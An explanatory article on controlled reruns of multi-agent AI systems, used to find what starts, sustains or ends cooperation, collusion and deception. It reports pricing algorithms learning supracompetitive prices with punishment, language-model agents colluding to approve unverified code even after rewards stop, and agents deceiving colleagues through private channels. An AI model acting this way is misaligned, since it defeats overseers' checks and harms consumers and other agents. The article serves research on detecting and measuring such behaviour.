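# Controlled reruns for finding what causes cooperation or collusion among AI agents

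## What a controlled rerun is and what it can settle

A controlled rerun is an experiment on a group of AI agents that learn or act together. A researcher saves the whole group at some moment, restarts it from there several times, changes one condition in some of the restarts, and compares what the agents do next. Evolutionary biologists run the same kind of experiment on frozen populations of microbes. With AI agents, the purpose is to find out why groups sometimes begin to cooperate, collude or deceive although nobody told them to. The record of a single run rarely shows the cause.

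### One run, three explanations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) describes a nearly minimal case, in which two programs set prices for two firms that sell the same product. Each unit costs either firm 2 to supply, and the programs choose among 100 possible prices up to 10. All buyers go to the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices match. Economic theory predicts a competitive price just above cost, at 2.03 or 2.13.

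Each program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each price and always charges the price with the highest estimate. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it just charged to nine-tenths of the old estimate plus one-tenth of the profit earned. In one run that Asker and colleagues follow round by round, the price settled at 8.89 in round 1,645 and stayed there.

Perhaps the reward did it. The programs earn profit, high prices bring profit, and any competent learner would end up in the same place.

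The learning rule is another possible cause. A program that updates only its estimate for the price it charged gets no information about what another price would have earned in that round. At a price of 8.89, each firm earns half of the 6.89 margin, about 3.4 a round, and could nearly double that by charging slightly less. But the program's estimates for lower prices date from earlier rounds, when the rival often charged even less, and they are too low for the program to try those prices again.

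Chance is another possible explanation. The programs start from random estimates between 10 and 20, and the two firms' prices happened to match at a moment when neither program rated any other price higher. The prices had matched 22 times before without staying matched. Different starting estimates might have led to a different outcome.

Every price in the log fits all three explanations. The reward, the learning rule and the effects of the starting numbers were present in every round, so no part of the log shows what happens when one of them is missing. Watching for longer would not help, because the prices have stopped changing.

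Asker and colleagues ran the game from the start 100 times with different starting estimates. The final prices ranged from 5.06 to 10, with a median of 8.34, so the starting estimates determined how high the price went, but it was high every time. Then they changed the learning rule so that each program calculated what every price would have earned against the rival's current price, and corrected all 100 of its estimates at once. All 100 runs reached 2.13 after about 105 rounds. This is good evidence that the learning rule matters, and it rules out the idea that any competent learner with this reward would have ended up at a high price.

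This was a fresh-start comparison, meaning the researchers ran new groups from the beginning under different conditions. It shows what tends to happen in games of this kind, but not whether the run that ended at 8.89 was already heading there at round 1,000, or whether the better learning rule would still have lowered the price once both programs had settled.

A controlled rerun would copy both tables at round 1,000 and restart from that copy several times. One restart changes nothing. It must end at 8.89 again, because nothing in this set-up is random after the starting estimates. If it doesn't, the copy is missing something. The other restarts each make one change: switching to the fuller learning rule, taxing the profit on prices above 5, or nudging a few of the estimates at random. If a changed restart ends differently from the unchanged one, the change caused the difference, because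 everything else was the same. Repeating the restarts from a copy made after round 1,645 would show whether the high price can still be undone. The fuller learning rule should undo it, since each program's estimates would then reflect the profit from undercutting.

### The terms

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses "agent" to mean an autonomous entity that perceives its environment, acts on it according to its own objectives, and changes it by doing so. An agent's policy, which economists call a strategy, is the rule that sets how likely it is to take each available action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent training, several agents learn in the same environment at the same time.

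Most such programs also need random numbers, for instance to try unfamiliar actions. A random-number generator produces them, and its starting number, the seed, determines the whole sequence. A saved state is everything needed to resume a run: what the agents have learned, what they remember, the condition of the environment, and the generator's position in its sequence.

The branch point is the moment in the original run where the restarts begin. Each version of the restart is called an arm, and the arm that changes nothing is the unchanged rerun. This rerun is used as the control instead of the original run. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a test suite built on simulated civilizations, does this because reloading a saved simulation can by itself change the random draws.

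Agents cooperate when they pass up gains each could take alone and the group does better as a result. Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of others or against the rules. An agent deceives another when it leads the other to act on something false and the falsehood serves its own objective. None of these definitions requires intention in the human sense.

The meaning of "collusion" is disputed. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies the word to any price above the competitive level, while acknowledging a narrower sense in which the firms' behaviour jointly sustains the price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, insist on the narrower sense, which requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes it unprofitable to cut prices. Asker's programs do not meet this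 requirement. They keep no memory of past prices and give no weight to future profit, so neither can punish the other.

Calvano and colleagues gave their programs both. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates much like Asker's. Here, though, the table has a separate set of estimates for every pair of prices the firms might have charged in the previous round, and each estimate includes later profits. With 15 prices per firm, the table has 3,375 entries. Once the programs had settled on high prices, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money. Buyers in both experiments would see much the same price, well above cost. But teaching a program what undercutting would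 earn in the current round, as was done successfully with Asker's pair, may not work when its rival will respond with a price cut in the next round.

### Why several learners are harder than one

Suppose one agent learns in an environment that does not react to its learning. If an unlucky early draw gives it a wrong estimate, later experience corrects it. Under certain conditions, Q-learning in a stationary environment provably converges to the best policy.

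When a second agent is also learning, the effect of one random choice can grow. Suppose agent A tries a low price at random. Agent B's profit drops, so B lowers its estimate of what its current price earns and switches to another. That changes what A earns, so A revises its own estimates, and B now faces a different A. Two copies of the run that differed in one random draw may soon have little in common. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this a moving target, and write that most of what researchers know about a single learner no longer holds when several learn at once. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), another survey, traces the movement to the structured learning of the other agents, so it can't be treated as background noise and averaged away.

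The pricing experiments support this. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions with identical settings and two identical firms. Both firms ended up charging the same constant price in little more than a quarter of the sessions; the rest had unequal prices, cycles, or both. They write that how the programs coordinate "depends on the specific history of their interactions". Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer learning algorithm in the same kind of market and found that the rival's learned response made a price cut unprofitable in only 36% of the cases tested. In the other cases, the gain from cutting was usually on the order of hundredths of a percent. So pairs with the same reward and learning rule differed in whether they punished price cuts.

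*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) also proves that chance alone can determine the outcome among Q-learning firms that experiment for a while and then stop. If every firm happens to charge the high price throughout the experimental phase, none learns that undercutting is profitable, and the price stays high. The same argument applies to the competitive price. The proof relies on one rather special sequence of random draws, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) describes a less contrived route, in which two learners reach the same high price just as their experimenting dies out and then almost never update the estimates that could lead them away from it.

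Agents that learn together adapt to one another. Han (2021), in *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay*, took pricing agents from ten separate training runs and paired them across runs. Profits were consistently lower than when each agent played the partner it had learned with. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) reports the same overfitting to the rival. An agent's behaviour therefore depends partly on its partner, so a researcher who restores one agent and surrounds it with new ones is running a different experiment. *Bias Cascade* (2026), on simulations of social behaviour with language models, similarly counts the full group as one experimental unit, so a hundred agents in one run are one observation.

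### Learning in the weights and change in the context

Training changes stored numbers in all the agents discussed so far. Asker's programs keep those numbers in a table, while a neural network keeps them in its weights, the parameters that turn an input into an output. Here, "weight training" means changing these stored numbers. The saved state must then include the weights and whatever the training procedure carries from one update to the next.

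A language-model agent can behave differently as its context grows, even though its weights stay the same. The context is the text the model responds to, which may include instructions, earlier messages and the agent's own notes. The state saved for a rerun is therefore mostly a transcript, together with the environment and the exact model and settings. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for long-running social simulations, branches runs this way. It restores the environment to its state at the fork, and each agent resumes with the memory window it had in the parent run.

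Researchers can rerun groups of agents whose saved state is a transcript and groups whose saved state is a network's weights, but the two allow different experiments. With a transcript, researchers can delete the chat and keep the private notes, or wipe everything to get a fresh agent again. There is no comparably simple way to remove one episode from a network's weights. The closest option is to return to an earlier saved state, which also removes everything the agent has learned since then.

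Findings about one kind may also not apply to the other. The pricing agents' collusion tends to collapse when the partner changes. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) replaced one of two colluding language-model agents. The remaining agent kept breaking the rule in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model, even though the reward had stopped and the newcomer never joined in.

Experience replay is a training technique that can be confused with a controlled rerun. As Han describes it, the agent stores past transitions (the situation, its action, the reward, and the next situation) in a fixed-length buffer and learns from samples of them. Learning from these samples does not rerun the environment or let other agents respond. A controlled rerun restarts the whole population of agents from a saved state, which should include any replay buffers.

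### What started it, what keeps it going, what would end it

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) asks what the agent would have done "had the setting been different", and notes that there may be no realistic simulation for testing this when an agent acts in the real world. Where there is one, a rerun shows the effect of one change on one group from one saved state. If chance still operates after the branch point, a single pair of restarts proves little. If the behaviour appears in 18 of 20 unchanged reruns and in 5 of 20 with a different reward, the effect is the difference between those two rates. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), on simulated online communities, therefore calls for paired runs from the same initial state, with enough repeats to estimate both probabilities. Only reruns from other saved states can show whether other groups would respond in the same way.

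What a researcher learns from a rerun depends on where it branches from the original run. To find what started a behaviour, they have to branch before it appears and see which change prevents it. To find what keeps it going, they branch after it has formed and remove conditions that might be sustaining it. To find what would end it, they also branch after it has formed, but try remedies, which may include conditions absent from the original run.

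Cahyono's experiment shows that what starts collusion can differ from what keeps it going. Two language-model agents check each other's work on computer code. They are allowed to approve it only after seeing the partner's complete log, but the channel between them is too narrow to carry one. The reward usually favours approval anyway. In runs started from scratch, pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start it. The saved pairs couldn't show this because they were all already colluding. When the agents in those pairs were told that the reward had stopped, both still approved unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, across the three models. Wiping both agents' memory at the same point brought all three figures to zero, so by then the record in their contexts was keeping the collusion going.

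Operators may not want to erase everything their agents remember. Cahyono also widened the channel enough to fit complete logs, left the memories in place, and planted faulty work. The colluding agents approved the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases.

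## Choosing a measure of cooperation, collusion or deception

Cahyono could count collusion directly because every approval of unverified work broke the agents' rule. Few experiments have such a clear measure. In a pricing game, for example, no single price breaks a rule, so the researcher has to decide before the first restart which pattern of prices, profits or reactions will count as collusion.

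Average price, joint profit, the frequency of price wars and the tone of the agents' messages may all differ between the two arms of a rerun, and with only a few restarts in each arm, one of them will probably differ by luck. Someone who picks the measure afterwards will tend to pick that one. It is safer to write down in advance the quantity, the rounds over which to average it, the threshold, and what to do with runs that never settle. Calvano and colleagues, for example, treated a run as settled once both programs' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, and stopped any run that had not settled after a billion rounds.

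The measure must also distinguish agents that collude from agents that have failed to learn to compete. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that their Q-learning programs held back output, which raises prices, and called this collusion. But Calvano and colleagues point out that the programs held back even more output when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profit, and such programs cannot punish a rival for producing more.

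### Profit gain

Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

All three are profits per firm per round. Firms earn the competitive profit when each charges the price that is best for a single round, given the other's price. They earn the monopoly profit when they charge the prices that maximise their joint profit. The measure is therefore 0 under full competition and 1, or 100%, under full collusion.

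In their main market, each unit costs 1 to supply, the two products are close substitutes, and some customers buy neither. With 1,000 potential customers, their demand formula implies that each firm earns about 222.9 a round at the competitive price of 1.47 and 337.5 at the monopoly price of 1.92. Suppose both programs settle on 1.78, the most common shared price in the setting they studied most closely. Each then earns 323.0, and the profit gain is (323.0 − 222.9) / (337.5 − 222.9), or 87%. The price, however, is only about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The two measures differ because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price. If a rerun is likely to move prices only in that range, price is the more sensitive measure.

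Calvano and colleagues combined 100 learning rates with 100 speeds at which random experimentation dies away, and ran 1,000 sessions for each of the 10,000 combinations. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. It was 85% in the setting they studied most closely, and fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

A small gain on this scale is weak evidence of collusion, because the 15 available prices don't include the exact competitive price, and two programs that compete as hard as they can may still show a gain of about 12%. Early in training, random experimentation also looks like collusion, because a price chosen at random is usually above the competitive level. This affects any branch point before the agents have settled. Calvano and colleagues corrected for it by comparing the programs with imaginary ones that experiment equally often and charge the competitive price the rest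 of the time.

A high profit gain can also have very different causes. Asker's two programs settled at a price of 8.89, which is a profit gain of about 86% if the highest permitted price, 10, counts as the monopoly price. That is nearly the same as the average for Calvano's programs, even though Asker's cannot punish a rival.

### Forcing one agent to break the pattern

The forced price cut in Calvano's experiment tests whether the rival punishes a price cut. The researchers first froze both strategies, so the programs kept choosing prices but stopped learning. Otherwise, they could not have separated a reaction the rival had already learned from one it was learning during the test. They then forced one program to cut its price and handed control back to it.

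When a pair has settled at 1.78, the rival responds in the round after the forced cut by lowering its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the cut was large or small. The program that made the cut now prices slightly above its rival. Both prices then climb, usually returning to where they started within five to seven rounds. The last step is to compare the cutter's total profit over the whole episode, with later rounds given slightly less weight, to what it would have earned by staying at 1.78. The cut lowers its total profit by 3% to 4% on average. Where a pair had settled into a cycle of prices, the researchers forced a cut from every point of the cycle and counted the average as one observation.

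If one agent in Asker's pair, frozen at 8.89, were forced to cut its price, its rival would not react, and the agent that made the cut would lose nothing afterwards. The forced cut therefore distinguishes two pairs that have almost the same profit gain.

This test is a small controlled rerun, with the unforced continuation as its control. The researcher should run it on a copy of the saved state, because the forced cut would otherwise become part of the history under study. Language-model agents have no weight training to switch off, but the forced move stays in their context. Their replies also vary between attempts, so a single forced move is weak evidence of how they usually react.

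### The dispute over spurious collusion

Economists call collusion "spurious" when high prices come from faulty learning and are not sustained by punishment. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) applies the term to Q-learning programs without memory. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) reviews work in which programs reach high prices because they can explore only a little. It also reviews work in which similar programs happen to synchronize their experiments, so that each draws the wrong lesson from the other's prices.

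Even a price war may not be punishment. The firms in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) estimate demand from past data with standard statistics and maximize only current profit, which rules out collusion of any kind. Their prices approach the competitive level in the long run, but before then both firms repeatedly jump to collusive prices and undercut each other back down. An observer with only the price record could mistake this for a cartel that keeps breaking up and re-forming. Forcing one firm to cut its price gives better evidence because the experimenter knows what set off the reaction.

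Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, argue that researchers have read far too much into high prices, which may come from unstable learning, exploration, or errors in the neural networks that newer programs use instead of a table. Of the nine peer-reviewed studies they review, three never forced an agent to deviate to test whether the others would punish it, and some of the others found only a weak reaction. One study of neural-network agents, by Friedrich and colleagues, found that a forced deviation left profits almost unchanged. Pai and colleagues accept punishment as credible only for table-based Q-learning with a short memory, and consider it fragile even there. Their verdict on neural networks may be too sweeping, since *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports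 deep-learning agents whose high prices do depend on reward and punishment.

Of the evidence Pai and colleagues cite, the hardest to explain as collusion comes from Epivent and Lambin, who in 2024 forced a program in Calvano's market to raise its price. The rival cut its own price, as if to punish the increase the way it punishes a cut. A firm that wants high prices has no reason to punish a rival for raising them. Pai and colleagues conclude that the reaction looks more like unstable learning than a strategy. On this view, the programs have learned what to do at the price where they settled, but they react badly to any other price and eventually drift back.

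Calvano's data contain a partial answer. After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices below the level of the cut before they recovered. We would not expect a system that merely drifts back to its resting point to move further away first. Punishments were also harsher where profit gains were higher (correlation 0.76). Neither fact explains why a program would punish a price rise.

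I would say the two sides are partly answering different questions.

If a rival cuts its price after any surprise, undercutting it is unprofitable, whatever led the rival to learn that reaction. The loss from undercutting is therefore the right measure for predicting whether the high price will last. But a forced price cut is not enough to show that the programs learned to punish *because* it protects the high price. Adding a forced price rise takes little extra work and shows whether the rival also cuts its price after a rise.

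Forcing a single price cut also tests only one way of cheating. A rival that punishes a single cut might still lose to a program that undercuts it every third round. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites a proof of concept in which the familiar sequence (the rival cuts, prices recover, the cheater loses) comes from strategies that are neither stable nor built on reward and punishment. A systematic test would have to check every way one program could deviate. Earlier researchers did this for a market with two prices, and the 2026 paper extends the check to 15 prices.

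Calvano and colleagues had already done part of this. They froze the rival, calculated the best possible strategy against it, and compared that with what the program had learned. In about half of the sessions, neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy once prices had settled. Across all sessions, the average shortfall was 0.2%. The profit gain was 85% both in the sessions that passed this test and in those that failed, so it could not be used to predict which sessions would pass.

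A threat to punish is credible only if carrying it out makes sense for the punisher, which also loses money in a price war. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, found no evidence of credible threats among their trained pairs. A frozen program punishes regardless, but one that keeps learning may learn to let a price cut pass because doing so is more profitable. Forcing a price cut on frozen strategies therefore shows what deters cheating at the time they were copied, but not how long the deterrent will last.

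The test can also miss high prices that matter. Chica and colleagues prove that firms can sustain a high price without punishment, through "naive collusion". *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* quotes Abada and colleagues as saying that the harm lies in the price, not in the strategy behind it. A rerun can report both the loss from a forced price cut and the profit gain. If a change in the reward lowers the profit gain but leaves the loss unchanged, the agents have moved to a lower price and are still punishing cuts.

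### Regret in joint tasks

Many groups of agents divide up work and have no prices to compare. For these groups, the question is whether some agents serve themselves at the group's expense. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures this with regret, the difference between the best score the group could have reached and the score it did reach. In its tasks, a known formula scores every combination of choices. In one task, language-model agents act as software engineers, and each claims at most one job. The score rises with the number and priority of the jobs done, and falls with the effort they take and with duplicate claims.

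Low regret is a reasonable measure of cooperation, but high regret is a poor measure of collusion because a clumsy group has it too. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also calculate each agent's own regret, which is how much more that agent could have earned if everyone else's choices had stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. If outsiders each missed out on 7 points and members on 2, the advantage is 5. Clumsiness across the whole group raises both averages, so it largely cancels out.

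They also had a language model read the agents' messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. For each of 19 models, they compared the outcomes of runs that had only a public channel with runs that also gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, with no hint that they should collude. Both conditions used the same ten seeds.

The ratings rose by 0.51 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The private channel therefore changed what the agents wrote, with no detectable effect on the coalition's advantage. Advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, close to the nine or ten expected by chance.

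Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then choose actions that don't serve the plan. Agents also did this when told to collude. A pair running on the model Kimi K2 gained little even when both could choose before everyone else, although better choices were open to them. Looking only at the messages would have led the researchers to overestimate the harm, while looking only at the actions would have hidden the attempt, which a more capable model might carry through.

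One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did gain a significant advantage from the private channel in a follow-up with 50 seeds. The researchers present this result as exploratory because they picked the model after its effect looked large in the first round. They also note that a private channel gives two agents both secrecy and more room to communicate, and that their comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

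### What to record for deception

Counting false statements is a bad way to measure deception. In another of Nakamura's tasks, hostile agents repeatedly claim that a colleague is away all week, and others come to believe it. An honest agent that repeats the claim makes a false statement, but it is a victim of the deception and gains nothing from it.

Agents can also deceive with true statements. In one exchange from the software task, two agents agree in private to steer the others away from a job they want. One of them then publicly advises a colleague to take a review task because it would be less work for her. This may well be true, and only the private message shows why the agent gave the advice.

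The log has to contain what the speaker had observed by the time it spoke, including its private information and every message it had received. Without this, a lie looks the same as a mistake. The log also needs separate entries for the listener's beliefs and actions before and after the message, because one can change without a matching change in the other. As the number of hostile agents grew, belief in the false claim rose roughly in proportion, while the group's score was less affected. When each hostile agent lied about a different colleague, fewer of the lies were believed but the score fell further.

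Finally, the researcher needs to know what the speaker gained. Some of the colluding agents tried to deceive others by claiming authority they did not have, and in the worst case their regret rose to 2.65 times its former level because they all went for the same job. To measure the gain directly, the researcher can restart the run just before the deceptive message, replace that message with an accurate one, and compare the speaker's payoff in the two arms.

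Reading the transcripts can't replace these records, because people don't always agree on what the transcripts show. When three people rated the same 36 transcripts, their agreement was 0.76 on whether collusion had occurred and 0.51 on whether the agents had tried to persuade, deceive or manipulate others, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### A clean default

Suppose a saved pair of agents keeps charging high prices after the researcher removes the condition that seemed to cause them. Their shared history may be keeping prices high, or any two agents of this kind might charge that much when they first meet, in which case nothing has persisted. To tell which is true, the researcher needs agents with no shared history to behave in a known, non-collusive way under the same conditions.

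Cahyono's experiment has a baseline for collusion, because fresh pairs never colluded without a reward. Fresh agents also rejected planted faulty work once the channel could carry complete logs, so Cahyono could judge whether the former colluders had recovered by comparing them with fresh agents.

A default is harder to measure for pricing agents because it depends on when you measure it. Calvano and colleagues split up their trained pairs, matched the programs with strangers and switched off random experimentation. The average profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of the coordination depended on the particular pairing. But the programs were still learning, and they returned to high prices in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. Their default would therefore be close to competitive if measured in the first few rounds, but not if measured much later.

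Luo and colleagues, who call the same formula the "collusion index", found that strangers can also end up below the competitive level if they don't adapt to each other. A low figure may reflect two strategies that fit together badly, so it is weak evidence that either program has learned to compete. Strangers reached about 70% within 10,000 rounds when they learned fast and started with strategies that had colluded in training. The fresh pairs in a rerun therefore need the same learning settings and number of rounds as the saved pairs. They also have to be real strangers, because partners that had trained together could exceed 80% with little or no further learning. Luo and colleagues drew again whenever chance matched a program with its training partner or with itself.

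A language model's default has to be measured for the particular model and prompt, because a model with an empty context still has habits from its training. In Luo's pricing game, a model with no history and no strategic advice averaged about 11% on the collusion index across a range of opponents. With the same instructions and a record of earlier play against a program that colluded robustly, it scored about 26%.

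## Saving the state and making a run repeatable

Asker's pricing pair is easy to save, because the two tables are the whole state and nothing random happens after the start.

With larger populations, the saved copy may leave something out, or the computer may produce slightly different numbers even from a complete copy. An incomplete copy is usually worse. Slightly different numbers add noise that averages out over enough restarts, but a missing item can push every restart in the same direction, and running more restarts won't correct that error.

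### What to save when the agents are training

| Item | What happens to a restart without it |
|---|---|
| Every agent's weights | The agents act differently from the first move. If only some of them come back, they face strangers. |
| Optimizer state | The optimizer is the procedure that changes the weights, and it usually keeps running averages from earlier updates. If these start again from zero, the first updates have the wrong size and can knock a settled agent off its policy. |
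| Counters | Many programs experiment less, or learn more slowly, as training goes on. One of Calvano's programs with its round count back at zero would return to charging random prices. |
| Experience buffer | The agent learns only from what happens after the restart, so its first updates rest on a few similar rounds. |
| Pool of past opponents | Some training methods keep old copies of the agents to play against. Without them, agents meet only one another's latest versions and may lose the ability to beat older strategies. |
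| Environment | Unfinished matches start over or resume in the wrong position. |
| Schedule of matches | Agents meet different partners, in a different order. |
| Each random-number generator | Later draws differ from the original's. If the researcher sets the original seed again, the restart repeats draws that the run already used at its beginning. |

A saved environment can easily be incomplete. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) describes a training method that branches from saved moments in simulated robot tasks and Atari games, and it lists the state to save. Besides joint positions and velocities, the list for the robot tasks includes the number of steps so far, the environment's random-number state, and the running statistics that rescale what the agent observes. If those statistics aren't saved, the agent receives different numbers for the same scene.

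Timers are also part of the state, though a picture of the scene would not show them. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduces Interphyre, a two-dimensional physics simulator in which many puzzles count as solved only after two objects have stayed in contact for a set time. Its saved state therefore includes how long each contact has lasted. If restoring the state put every object back in place but reset the timers to zero, a puzzle that was about to be solved would take longer, and the objects might separate first.

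Some simulators' snapshots are incomplete by design. A snapshot in the physics simulator Genesis World omits the objects' shapes and the solver's settings. According to Genesis World's *Checkpoints and simulation state*, the result of restoring it into a differently built scene is undefined. Restoring also resets simulated time to zero, so anything the researcher scheduled by simulated time would happen late.

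Others cannot restore a state exactly. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports that in PhysX, a widely used physics engine, restored trajectories drift by millimetres to centimetres once objects touch. The paper's replay tool therefore rebuilds the scene from the seed and reapplies every recorded action from the first step, which matches the original bit for bit. This worked only after the researchers had also recorded some values from outside the physics, such as how wide the robot had been told to open its gripper, which one benchmark partly uses to judge success.

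Replaying from the start is less useful when a population of agents is still being trained. It reproduces the weights at the branch point only if every update since the beginning repeats exactly, so researchers usually need to save those weights.

The schedule of matches is much like the order of training data for a language model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could recompute any step. Four things are saved so that the data stream can resume: how many documents the run has taken from each source, how many times it has been through each source, the state of the generator that picks the next source, and the text left over from the last batch. The equivalent for a league of agents would be to save who has played whom, the state of the generator that picks the next pairing, and any matches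 still in progress.

### What to save for language-model agents

A language-model agent's weights stay fixed, so the researcher saves a record of its context instead. This record needs to include every message the agent received, in order, as well as its instructions and private notes. It should match the text the model actually received, because many systems shorten an agent's history before each call. *SocioVerse2*, for example, gives each agent only its last eight actions by default. An agent restored with its full history would have more information than it had in the original run.

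Tools have state too. If the transcript shows an agent writing a file and the file is missing after the restart, the agent may conclude that a colleague deleted it. Tool output can also change between runs when the tools work correctly. *Exact-Input Optimizer-Batch Replay*, part of the documentation for the training library retrain, warns that a timestamp, a generated file path or a database message can alter the next prompt and everything after it, even when all the seeds match. SocioVerse2 avoids part of this problem by downloading outside data before a simulation starts and reading only stored copies during the run.

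Shared memory is easy to miss because it belongs to no particular agent. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates 12,278 people leaving a stadium. For speed, the program keeps the exits and navigation maps in memory shared by all simulations on the server. It has to reset and reload them whenever it switches between simulations, or people in one branch could head for an exit that exists only in another.

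The last items to save are the exact model version and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which sets how often the model picks a less likely word. A provider may put a new model behind an old name, and the restarted agents would then behave differently despite having the same memories. The models in Cahyono's experiment differed widely in how often they kept colluding, so researchers could easily mistake the effect of an unnoticed model change for an effect of the experiment.

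### Why a complete copy can still run differently

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. The order of a sum can therefore change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a 2025 post of the same name by the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

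In the first line, 0.1 is so small that it is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to 10²⁰. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first.

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers at every layer. Donaghy and colleagues explain that a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most neural networks) may split one sum into thousands of parts, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. Chips also differ in how often they round when they multiply and add, and in whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same seed gives different random sequences on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU. A state saved on one kind of machine may therefore continue differently on another.

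Results can also differ on a single machine. Thinking Machines Lab argues that when language models generate text, the main cause is the varying number of requests from other users. A server processes requests together in batches, and the small programs that run on the GPU, called kernels, divide up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Willison (2025) quotes the company's point that servers running on other kinds of chip have the same problem. A common explanation is that parts of a GPU add to the same total in an order that varies, but the company says that the calculation usually doesn't involve this kind of addition.

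So a researcher can send the same request twice at temperature 0 and get different rounding because more people were using the server the second time. If two candidate words are almost equally likely, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's page about the post, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

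Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by writing kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B then gave identical outputs, with an overhead of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. They also worked with another project, slime, to make reinforcement learning of language models fully repeatable. Another system, LLM-42, generates text at normal speed, checks it, and goes back when the check fails, so that only requests that need repeatability are slowed.

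*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that changing the number of GPUs a model is split across, for example from two to four, may also change its outputs. The paper describes another mismatch in reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates the agents' actions and another updates their weights. The two programs calculate different probabilities for the same text, so the agent learns from its own actions as if a slightly different agent had taken them. Kernels that add numbers in a fixed order can remove both problems.

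Training does involve races, and *DASH* (2026) describes one in attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. When training works backwards through the model to work out how to change the weights, the standard fast method adds up contributions in whatever order they arrive. Fixing the order can lower throughput by up to 37.9%, but the paper's better scheduling makes the fixed-order backward step up to 1.28 times faster. Donaghy and colleagues' stricter method, which gives identical results across different kinds of chip, also loses some speed, because every chip has to add in the same order instead of the order that runs fastest on it.

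In a smaller experiment, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found that the training software's deterministic mode made runs on one machine repeat exactly, with no loss of speed. However, the weights differed from those in the normal mode from the first steps. Someone who wants to reproduce a particular run therefore has to switch the deterministic mode on before that run begins. Switching it on only at the restart makes the restarts match one another but not the original run.

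Asynchronous data collection is another source of variation. In large training runs, many workers play matches at the same time, and the learning program takes the results as they come in. If one worker is a few milliseconds late, the program updates on another match first, and the next matches use slightly different agents. To prevent this, the researcher can make the program wait for all the workers and then sort the results. It may also be enough to record the order in which the results arrived and use the same order after the restart.

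With a hosted model, the researcher can do little about any of this, because the provider decides which chips to use, how to batch requests, whether to accept a seed, and when to replace the model.

### How a rounding error becomes a different outcome

Suppose an agent cuts its price whenever a random draw between 0 and 1 falls below a certain probability. That probability is 0.4999999 in one copy of the run and 0.5000001 in the other. If the draw is exactly 0.5, the agent keeps its price in the first copy and cuts it in the second. A gap this small changes about one choice in five million, but it can widen with each update, and a long run contains millions of choices. Once one choice differs, the other agents see different prices and learn different things.

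Single networks are already sensitive to such differences. In 2021, Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight by a single bit, the smallest possible change, and found that training then produced a substantially different network. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the same sensitivity in a language model with 150 million parameters. The researchers tried to reproduce the released model from its original seed and settings, and missed it by more than the 1% they had allowed in advance. To find out why, they trained the model again with the same seed, code and settings for the first 7,500 of 38,157 steps. On the paper's measure, this rerun differed from their first reproduction by 1.12, almost as much as the reproduction differed from the released model (1.15). They should therefore have expected about this much mismatch even if they had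 copied every setting correctly.

The differences can appear after a single update. retrain's developers ran one update twice with the same data, starting weights and random-number state. The loss, which measures the model's error, was identical, but the two updates differed by 8.2% to 8.4% of their size.

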